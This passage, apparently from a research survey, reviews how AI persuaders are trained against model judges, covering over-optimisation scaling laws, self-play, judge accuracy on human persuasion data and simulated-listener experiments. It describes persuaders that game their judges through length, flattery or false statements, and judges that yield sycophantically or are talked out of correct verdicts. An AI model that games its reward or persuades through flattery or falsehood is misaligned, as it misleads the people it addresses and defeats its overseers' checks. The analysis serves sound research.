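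Yet over-optimisation occurs in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is because the judge's errors are related to quality. The features it over-rewards may also make a text worse. Length is the standard example. Suppose the judge learned from leaflets of 100 to 400 words, where longer leaflets were more persuasive, and now adds a point for every hundred words. Beyond 400 words residents stop reading, but the score keeps rising. Best-of-n can do only limited damage because it chooses among lengths that the persuader already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make the leaflets longer in every round.

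Length can be a misleading sign of persuasiveness even within the range the judge has seen. The longer leaflets may have worked because they contained more information, in which case padding would raise the score without making a leaflet more persuasive. Removing the reward for length may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods, found that a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. A persuader that can't gain from length could still raise its score by adding statistics or flattery, or by sounding more confident.

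A judge's error can also slow training without any reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad output a middling score can stall reinforcement learning. If the average leaflet scores 0.4 and the best possible one scores 0.9, a useless leaflet that the judge scores at 0.6 looks like an improvement, and the persuader may spend a long time writing similar ones.

### How over-optimisation grows

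Measuring these effects with people would require an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They then trained smaller judges on its choices between pairs of answers and optimised GPT-3 models against those judges. The gold score generally rose at first and later fell, following a different curve for each method:

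best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants α and β describe how strongly optimisation helps at first and how strongly it backfires later. They depend on the judge and the method. For best-of-n, the researchers calculated the divergence from the number of drafts:

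KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The table compares the Gaussian model, with a correlation of 0.3, to a best-of-n curve with invented parameters (α = 0.5 and β = 0.125). Gains are in standard deviations.

| Drafts | KL | d | Gain with Gaussian errors | Gain with over-optimisation |
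|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.27 | 0.33 |

In this example the over-optimisation curve peaks at about 150 drafts. With 12 or 20 drafts, the numbers Hackenburg and colleagues used in their trials, the two predictions are so close that they would be hard to distinguish in an experiment. Success at that scale is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with thousands of drafts or a long run of reinforcement learning.

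Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger judges and judges trained on more data were more robust to optimisation, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

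Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so equal values of d don't mean equal amounts of optimisation across methods. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### What later work confirmed and revised

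*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. So training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives an upper limit, not the exact value. If a model can write only two answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 however many drafts it writes, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same draft twice, so it is a good approximation for whole leaflets but a poor one for a system that picks from a short list of strategies.

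True quality also need not fall. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n follows one of four patterns as n grows: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Having at most one turning point makes it easier to find, but finding it still requires some measurements of true quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using labelled outcomes to check how quality changes with a draft's rank by score. The council could survey residents about leaflets from the top tenth and top hundredth of the judge's ranking. If the top hundredth did no better, selecting more strictly would be pointless.

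Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is much smaller than log M, the persuader leaves some of the judge's knowledge unused. If it is much larger, the persuader risks exploiting the judge's errors. They liken the whole process to picking the best of many Gaussian draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the model at the start of this section.

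They tested the rule with judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. It fitted well, although for the smallest judge a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Either way, returns to data diminish quickly. Over that range M grew 500-fold, but √log M grew by only 40 per cent.

Retraining the judge between rounds should help more. If a training run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh judge for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gain of

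β × d × log k

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it does not account for the winner's curse, which affects fresh judges too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea and found that over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds. However, with some ways of choosing each round's starting model, training did not recover from early over-optimisation.

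Using several judges is another partial remedy, as the title of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) indicates. It should work best when the judges make different errors. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with one another far more than with people, so a panel of prompted judges may share many mistakes.

The experiments behind these curves treated another model's score as the truth, so they measured only the gap between two models. Training for persuasion adds a gap between the data and the goal, because people who say a leaflet convinced them may not have changed their minds. The values of α and β could therefore be much less favourable for persuading people.

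### Self-play with a fallible referee

A model that learns to beat its earlier versions in a persuasion contest may have learned something about the judge rather than about persuasion. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where the rules always identify the winner correctly.

In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on two tasks, one scored by rules and one by a judge. In the first, two models negotiate over books, hats and balls, and the rules determine what each side gains from the deal. In the second, a sales agent tries to persuade a customer to accept a follow-up contact, and a general language model scores both sides. A simulated customer rewarded for resisting might learn to refuse everything, and one rewarded for agreeing might learn to give in at once, so the researchers reward it for behaving realistically. The judge therefore has to assess both how well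 the agent sells and how believable the customer is.

The main argument for letting both sides learn is that a persuader trained against a fixed opponent learns that opponent's peculiarities and then does worse against others. An opponent that keeps changing is harder to exploit in this way, but the judge stays the same, so both sides can still exploit its peculiarities.

Comparing two texts on the same topic removes some errors. If the judge scores every leaflet about recycling too highly, both sides benefit equally. But self-play can make errors about style worse, because the rival learns to exaggerate the same features as the persuader, and so the gain from exaggerating them further doesn't shrink as it would against a fixed rival. Suppose that each extra hundred words multiplies the odds of winning by 2.7. Against a fixed rival that writes 300 words, a 600-word leaflet already wins 95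 per cent of the time, and another hundred words would raise that only to 98 per cent. Against a copy that also writes 600 words, the same addition raises the chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. The copy soon learns to write 700 words as well, and adding another hundred then has the same effect again.

A rival that can reply offers some protection because it can point out a false statistic to the judge. The debate experiments described later measured how well this works when the right answer is known.

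Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose that leaflets built on personal stories beat leaflets built on statistics, statistics beat expert endorsements, and endorsements beat stories, each 75 per cent of the time. A persuader that starts with statistics can switch to stories, then to endorsements, and then back to statistics. Each switch improves its results against the previous version, but the third returns it to its original strategy.

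Elo ratings can hide a cycle in self-play. Suppose each version plays only its predecessor and wins 75 per cent of the time, but the fourth version is identical to the first. Each step adds about 191 points, so the fourth version is rated 572 points above the first. The Elo formula then predicts that the fourth would win 96 per cent of contests between them, when it would actually win half.

A common remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents. In the sales task, Wang and colleagues have the current versions of both models play each other 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining contests, one current model plays an older version of the other. In the example above, the fourth version would win 50, 25 and 75 per cent of its contests against the first three, an average of 50 per cent, which shows no improvement.

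Self-play can cycle even with a good judge, just as rock-paper-scissors is circular despite its clear rules. Adding a pool of past opponents doesn't correct the judge's errors, because a trick that fools the judge will work against old opponents too. Ratings from such a pool can rise steadily while the effect on residents stays the same. Only a test outside the contest, ideally with people, can show absolute progress.

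### Barnes's case that persuasion is easy to train

The theory leaves open how good a judge developers could afford to build. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) argues that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because feedback is cheap. A developer could pay people 20 dollars an hour to chat with a model and then report their opinions. At that rate, 100 million dollars would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Barnes also thought that much of persuasion consists of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and faked empathy or group loyalty, which models can learn more easily than long, consistent arguments.

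Thirty million chats would be about 530 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. If each chat counted as one comparison, the rule of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the best achievable gain would rise by only about 25 per cent. This is a rough extrapolation from a different kind of data, but it suggests that money alone would not bring a dramatic improvement. Collecting chats with each new version of the persuader would probably help more than collecting the same number at the start.

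Barnes raised strong objections to this case. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution has probably left few easy ways to change people's minds. Attempts at extreme persuasion, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Political campaigning seemed to have small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. In the Gaussian model, these objections correspond to a small σ. If no leaflet can move people far, choosing between leaflets gains little, even with a perfect judge.

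Later evidence has weakened this objection for stated opinions, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI conversations had an effect of roughly 13 points. This result doesn't refute the evolutionary argument, which concerns important changes in behaviour after brief contact with a source that people have no reason to trust. Barnes also noted that long relationships might persuade people when short conversations don't, since friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do.

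Barnes's other objection is that answers given straight after a chat capture only short-term, stated belief. In the model, this lowers ρ. How much it matters depends on whether some messages' effects fade faster than others'. If every message lost 60 per cent of its effect within a month, immediate answers would still rank the messages correctly. If the effect of flattery wore off in a day and the effect of good information lasted, training on immediate answers would favour flattery. Follow-up surveys would show whether effects fade at different rates.

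Barnes estimated the chance that about 100 million dollars of dedicated effort would make each of three persuasion technologies possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave 15 per cent to highly competent persuasion, meaning an AI that could, about half the time, get people to trust it above other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might be lying. Barnes gave 30 per cent each to an AI companion with about as much influence on a person's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and to an assistant that people trust for advice and allow to filter their information. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and expected them to change a lot with more thought.

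## Validation studies: how well judges predict what persuades people

Researchers have tested judges against several kinds of human data, and the judges' accuracy has ranged from barely better than guessing to about 95 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in what the data record.

### What the data record

Comparisons of style are the easiest data to collect. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) introduces Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs made by having models rewrite short texts, such as headlines and debate remarks, to sound more or less persuasive. For each pair, three annotators chose the version with more persuasive language and rated how large the difference was. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement),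 partly because the researchers replaced annotations that matched the others too poorly. Pauli and colleagues state that they measured a style of writing, not whether it works, so a text could score highly without persuading anyone.

Ratings of argument quality measure persuasion a little more closely, although readers can admire an argument without changing their minds. In a collection from IBM, an argument's score is the weighted share of crowdworkers who rated it positively. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested judges on 15,000 pairs of these arguments.

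PersuasionBench, the benchmark in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, uses likes, which record behaviour. It pairs tweets with similar content that the same company account posted within 45 days of each other, and that differ by at least 40 percentile points in likes. The sender is therefore the same and the timing is close, but a like shows only that someone enjoyed or approved of a tweet, and a company's followers probably approve of the company already. The researchers defend the word "persuasion" by pointing out that models ranked similarly on other tasks, including one based on readers' changes of opinion. This is weak support, because more capable models tend to do better at most tasks.

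On ChangeMyView, users award a delta to say that a reply changed their view. The standard collection contains 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025, *I understand your perspective*). Only the original poster's delta counts, and *Change My View?* (2026) warns that this yes-or-no signal almost certainly misses smaller shifts. The posters had also invited people to challenge them, unlike residents who receive an unsolicited leaflet. All the comments date from before 2016, so they include no text by modern language models, which is the kind of text a training loop produces.

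Before-and-after ratings come closest to measuring attitude change. Anthropic released 3,939 records in which a reader rated agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument and rated the claim again. Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model on similar data from 56,283 conversations. A single reader's shift is noisy because people don't always give the same answer twice. The Persuasion for Good dataset records an action instead of a rating, with the amount people gave to charity after each of 1,017 conversations.

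### Accuracy against each kind of data

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 807 pairs of ChangeMyView replies, each pair containing one reply with a delta and one without. The table shows the results alongside those for the other comparisons.

| Human data | Prompted judges | Judges with training | Baseline |
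|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive-Pairs (style) | not tested | rank correlation 0.85 | 0.39, using only text length |
| IBM argument quality | 79–80% | not tested | 50% |
| Matched tweets | 57–62% (GPT-4o) | 76–81% | 50% |
| ChangeMyView pairs | 54–63% | 61–65% | 50% |

Judges are good at recognising persuasive style and much worse at predicting whose mind will change. The IBM figures leave out pairs on which the judge gave no consistent answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. The smaller of their two Gemma models changed its choice or declared a tie on 33.5 per cent of pairs, and the larger did so on 10.7 per cent.

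Accuracy on the IBM data also depended on how strongly people preferred one argument to the other. When the preference was strong, the smaller model agreed with people 93 per cent of the time and the larger one 95 per cent. When people were nearly evenly divided, the figures were only 55 and 57 per cent. A persuader's drafts of the same leaflet will often be close in quality, so accuracy on close pairs matters more for training than overall accuracy.

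GPT-4o's accuracy on tweets was 57 to 58 per cent without examples and 60 to 62 per cent with ten. Other general models were closer to chance. Training a much smaller model on the tweets raised accuracy to between 76 and 81 per cent, which shows how much data on the particular audience can help a judge. Another version, whose training data included the test pairs, reached only 81 to 82 per cent, which suggests that likes depend on much besides the text.

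People aren't necessarily better at such predictions. In the same study, the budgets that a large company's marketers gave to over 1,000 advertisements correlated only weakly with how the advertisements performed (between 0.04 and 0.21). Budgets are only a rough measure of what marketers expect to work, but the result suggests that 60 per cent accuracy may not be bad by human standards.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* concluded that most models were barely above chance at predicting persuasion but much better at producing it. When GPT-4o rewrote unsuccessful tweets, its versions earned an Elo rating of 1,251, compared with 979 for the originals and 1,357 for the successful human tweets. GPT-4o's rewrites would therefore beat the originals about 83 per cent of the time and the successful tweets about 35 per cent. (The abstract has the second comparison backwards,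 with GPT-4o losing only 36 per cent of the time.)

The contrast is less striking than it sounds. Improving a weak tweet may be easier than telling which of two similar tweets did better. More importantly, the ratings of the models' tweets came from a model judge, not from likes. That judge was the version trained on the test pairs, and it shared a base model and most of its training data with the researchers' tweet-writing model. That model's higher ratings than GPT-4's may therefore partly reflect this overlap. Still, a model could well write persuasively without being able to rank persuasive texts.

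Labruna and colleagues first showed their models both ChangeMyView replies at once, but the models tended to pick the second regardless of content. Scoring each reply separately gave 54 to 57 per cent accuracy, and including the original post raised this to between 59 and 62 per cent. In the best method, the model scored each reply on six persuasion strategies, such as justification and distraction, and a small trained network combined the scores. This method reached 64.5 per cent with OpenAI's o3.

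In the Gaussian model, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and choosing the best of 12 drafts would gain about 0.7 standard deviations. The correlation with average persuasiveness could be higher, because each delta reflects only one reader, or lower in a training loop, because drafts from one model are more alike than replies from different people.

The same method reduced the typical error in predicting Anthropic's opinion ratings to 0.82 points, from 1.44 with the better of two simple prompts. For donations, the error fell from 102 to 4.6. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning the usual range of answers. For example, a network trained on past donations learns roughly how much people give, which a prompted model has to estimate without that data.

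*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with a model judge's scores separating replies with deltas from other replies well. However, the benchmark omits its score for persuasive effect on counselling data because those data lack the patient's reaction, which suggests that the judge could read the poster's reaction in the debates. If so, the judge only had to recognise that the poster had just been persuaded, which is much easier than predicting it from the argument alone.

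### Where people and models disagree

Chen and colleagues also used their comparison of models with ChangeMyView posters to examine which features of a reply persuade each group. From 2,262 posts, they paired replies that had directly earned a delta with unsuccessful replies to the same post. They showed the models, which included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, one reply at a time. They left out deltas that came after a longer exchange, which let them credit each success to a single reply, but some of the "unsuccessful" replies may have persuaded the poster later in the conversation.

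Half the replies had earned a delta, so the kappa of 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the best model, corresponds to 59 per cent accuracy, and the kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o mini, the worst, corresponds to 54 per cent. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. The models had similar total error rates but often erred in opposite directions. In 38 per cent of all its judgments as the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted a reply that had not persuaded the real poster, and in 8 per cent it rejected a reply that had. For GLM-4.7 the figures were 13 and 31 per cent.

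The table gives odds ratios for several features. A value above 1 means the feature was associated with a changed view, and a value below 1 with an unchanged one. An asterisk marks associations too weak to distinguish from chance.

| Feature | People | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply with different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
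| Definite words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |

A persuader trained with these models as judges would learn to echo the resident's words and to avoid "we", although people don't seem to mind that word. It would have little reason to write more assertively, even though assertiveness is associated with slightly more success among people. The odds ratios for formatting such as bullet points were almost identical, at 1.05 for models and 1.06 for people, although the paper's abstract describes models as favouring it.

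Models also gave less weight to emotion and more to credibility than people did. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 per cent of people but an average of 24 per cent of models. This is weak evidence, because only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional. The more than 900 replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded 57 per cent of people and 66 per cent of models. Agreement between models and people did not differ measurably between posts about facts, values and policy.

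All the models were less likely to accept replies when asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. This change nearly reversed Gemini's pattern of errors. When predicting, it wrongly rejected replies in 38 per cent of judgments and wrongly accepted them in 9 per cent. Its answers under the two prompts matched for only 41 per cent of replies, compared with 90 per cent for GLM-4.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give in to whoever is addressing it, a form of sycophancy.

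Resistance increased most against strategies that included logical argument. The share of successful replies fell by 24 to 26 percentage points for those strategies and by 14 to 20 points for the others, so the choice of prompt could change which leaflet wins. The observer prompt brought most features' effects on the models closer to their effects on people, but it moved the effect of reply length further away. This is a modest reason to prefer an observer for choosing between drafts.

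### Sounding persuasive and winning by the rules

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding who argues best. On a platform called PERSUASIO, 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Most debates were between two systems, and only 12 were between two people.

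One ranking came from the outcomes of the debates. The rules, based on a formal theory of argument, allowed moves such as making a claim, asking why, giving reasons and conceding. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happened within the time or turn limit, the debate was a draw.

For the other ranking, crowdworkers read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgments. Individuals often disagreed (alpha was 0.188), but the overall ranking was similar across age groups, genders and political leanings, except among the small group of people over 70.

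Readers ranked all nine model systems above all 13 people for persuasiveness. Under the rules, however, a student came first and five of the top ten were people. The two systems that readers found most persuasive came 13th and 14th under the rules, and the winning student came 15th with readers. Giving models a team of specialised helpers and a database of arguments mostly made them sound more persuasive but did not reliably help them win.

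The models did worse under the rules than with readers, but their average position was still 8th, compared with about 14th for the students. A model lost when it made what it judged to be a losing concession, so the result depended partly on how readily it conceded. It could avoid defeat with poor arguments by refusing to concede, or lose with good ones by conceding too easily. With one topic, 13 students and no significance tests, the exact positions mean little.

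Neither ranking measures attitude change. The crowdworkers did not give their own views on government intervention before and after reading, and a person who concedes a debate may still believe the original claim. A reader may call a speaker persuasive because the speech is fluent or seems likely to persuade others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion because people give socially desirable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. Training on the crowdworkers' choices would reward a model for sounding persuasive, while training on the debate results would reward it for making opponents concede. Either might help the council, but the council would have to measure residents' opinions to find out.

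### Judges and their own model family

A judge may favour text written by the same model, or change its verdict more readily when that model argues against it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested the second possibility. Nine models judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or AI-written, and a persuader model then argued against each verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows how often three persuaders changed the verdict.

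| Persuader | Same model | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

Claude was most successful at persuading itself, but this doesn't prove that judges favour their own model family. Claude models were also persuaded more often than most judges across the study, while Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the most resistant, which may explain why it rarely persuaded itself. A fairer test would compare how the same judge responds to its own model and to an equally skilled model from another family. The study does show that a judge shouldn't negotiate with a persuader, because when another model's arguments changed a verdict, 70 per cent of the changes were away from the correct answer.

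Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and the judges' strictness, though labelling a response as the judge's own did change its score.

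*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also found no detectable preference among judges for their own model's text. It cites one study in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine were biased against it. In another, judges that never saw their own output favoured text from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Family bias therefore looks real in some settings, but it is not universal and not always large.

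If a judge gives all of its own drafts the same bonus, the bonus affects only comparisons with text by humans or other models. But the bias may differ between drafts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A persuader that judges its own drafts could then keep choosing its most typical leaflets, leaving less variety to select from. Using a different model as the final judge helps only partly, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

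De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model using its own judgments. For each moral dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders. Before and after training, it agreed with people on about 82 per cent of the IBM pairs that it had judged consistently both times. But the share of all pairs on which it gave no consistent verdict rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent after training.

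The model's arguments came to contain more words such as "must" and "should", the feature of style it had rewarded most strongly. On new moral dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its decision in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted users' framing of their problems more often. If the council's persuader trained itself in this way, its leaflets might become firmer without becoming more convincing.

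### What a "superpersuasive" debater showed

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, November 2025) presents DeepDebater, which prepares and delivers speeches for American competitive policy debate. Teams of agents built on GPT-4.1 mini search over three million pieces of evidence from real tournaments, draft arguments and criticise each other's drafts. In 20 simulated debates against cases written by people, a Gemini judge chose DeepDebater as the winner 85 per cent of the time.

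Gemini judged DeepDebater the winner in 17 of 20 debates, which is compatible with a true win rate between about 64 and 95 per cent. Claude, judging the same transcripts, gave DeepDebater 80 per cent. The paper reports 83 per cent for GPT-4.1, which is impossible for 20 debates with one winner each. GPT-4.1 belongs to the same family as the model behind DeepDebater, but its reported rate was no higher than Gemini's. The agreement between judges makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks, but all three could favour dense evidence and point-by-point rebuttal, which Gemini often praised in its decisions.

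Five experienced debate coaches also rated three of DeepDebater's arguments and three by people, without knowing which were which. DeepDebater's arguments averaged 4.3 out of 5 for quality, and the human ones averaged 3.7. This is evidence that the system can write good material for its format, though six arguments are a very small sample.

The results support the claim that DeepDebater beats human-written cases when models judge, but not that it is "superpersuasive". The researchers did not survey any audience's opinions before and after a debate. Policy debate also rewards specialised conventions that may put ordinary listeners off, so a system could win every round and still be no better than a volunteer at persuading a household to sort its food scraps.

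## Training experiments with a fixed simulated audience

Researchers who train persuaders often use a language model with fixed weights as the audience. This is cheap and lets them test every version of the persuader on the same listener, but results with other listeners matter more than the training score. Of five such studies published between May 2025 and October 2026, only one tested whether people preferred what its persuader wrote.

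### Predicting one listener's objections

The persuaders in *ToMAP* (May 2025) are Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The listener is a Qwen model with 7 billion, and its instructions make it oppose the claim at the start. Each side speaks three times. After every reply the listener rates its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4, and does the same for the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings give one score:

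S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

A listener that rates "every household should sort its food waste" at 3 and the opposite at 2 scores 0.625, while one that rates both at 3 scores 0.5. The persuader's reward is the rescaled rise in this score, minus small penalties for repetition and excessive length.

The method adds two aids to ordinary reinforcement learning. The persuader first lists three objections the listener might have. A small separate network then predicts how strongly the listener holds each one, and the persuader sees these predictions before it writes. The researchers trained the network on the answers of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen listener, and the network predicted the exact rating 60 per cent of the time.

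The table shows the average rise in agreement, in points out of 100, over three collections of topics. Training did not use the Llama or Phi-4 listeners.

| Persuader | Qwen listener (used in training) | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, with predictions too | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
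| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, with predictions too | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |

The Llama persuader's gains carried over to both new listeners. The Qwen persuader's carried over to the Llama listener, but on Phi-4 even the full method did hardly better than no training. The paper claims that this small Qwen model beats GPT-4o by 39 per cent, but that figure is an average over the three listeners, and GPT-4o was better at persuading Phi-4. The full method also worked on two larger listeners, raising the Qwen persuader's effect from 2.5 to 12.1 points on a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters and from 4.8 to 10.8 on GPT-4o mini.

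The predictions of the listener's ratings were more useful than the list of objections. A persuader trained with the list alone moved the Qwen listener by 11.9 points, less than one trained with neither aid. Giving the persuader the listener's true ratings instead of predictions raised the effect only from 19.2 to 19.4 points, so a rough idea of the listener's views worked almost as well as an exact one.

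Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the Qwen persuader to win quickly, as expected from a reward for immediate effects. When the researchers extended conversations from three turns each to ten, this persuader stopped making progress and finished only about one point ahead of the untrained model, while the persuader with predictions finished about 12 points ahead.

To check the simulated listener, human experts read 100 conversations and guessed the listener's final rating from what it had said. They were right 78 per cent of the time. This shows that the listener's ratings usually matched what it said, but not that a person who heard the same arguments would have reached the same opinion.

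### Choosing what to reveal

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (September 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a perfectly rational listener by choosing what information to provide. Suppose a resident will use the food bin only if the chance that it won't smell is at least 50 per cent, and currently thinks that chance is 30 per cent. If the council publishes the result of a perfect test, the resident will use the bin 30 per cent of the time. The council could instead announce a laxer test, which passes every odourless bin and three in seven smelly ones. The bin would then pass 60 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise the resident's estimate to exactly 50 per cent. The resident would therefore use the bin twice as often, despite knowing how lax the test is and reasoning correctly.

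The theory also implies that no test the council designs can raise a rational listener's estimate on average. The resident's estimate is 50 per cent after a pass and zero after a fail, which still averages 30 per cent when weighted by how likely each result is.

The experiment trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the listener. After reading the persuader's message, the listener chooses one of seven positions on a claim. The reward is the value of that position to the persuader minus the value of the position the listener would have taken without the message. Reinforcement learning significantly increased the persuader's reward, even with listeners it had not trained with, and made it comparable in persuasiveness to much larger models.

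In the theory, the council commits to a test and reports the result truthfully. The reward requires neither, because it depends only on the listener's position. A false statement that persuades the listener is rewarded as much as a true one, so the gains don't show that the model learned to persuade by selecting information honestly.

Before training, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations and found that the listener generally changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But the persuader in those conversations was DeepSeek-R1, a large model that had not trained against this listener. A persuader trained against one listener for a whole run is more likely to have found arguments that change the listener's position unreasonably.

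### Training against several kinds of reasoner

Varying the listener should make it harder to exploit. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people change their minds. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely if a defendant is guilty as if they are innocent, and the listener starts at 50 per cent. A Bayesian listener moves to 75 per cent. A conservative one stops part of the way:

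new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

With χ at 0.5, it moves to 62.5 per cent. Grether's model changes the weight of the old belief and of the evidence:

new belief ∝ (likelihood of the evidence)^β × (old belief)^α

With α at 1 and β at 2, the listener overreacts and moves to 90 per cent. The researchers also used some listeners that cling to a favoured belief and others that give extra weight to evidence that forms a coherent story.

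The cases come from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The persuader acts as the prosecution and presents the evidence over three rounds. GPT-5-mini plays the court, following one of the equations. The reward is the court's final belief in the defendant's guilt minus its starting belief of 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. The researchers trained three small models against Bayesian listeners only, and then trained fresh copies against a mixture of listeners.

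They tested the persuaders on mixed listeners and on listeners whose α and β were estimated from verdicts in 446 real court sessions. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Persuader | Mixed listeners: untrained | Mixed listeners: Bayesian training | Mixed listeners: mixed training | Fitted to verdicts: Bayesian training | Fitted to verdicts: mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
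| Qwen 7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

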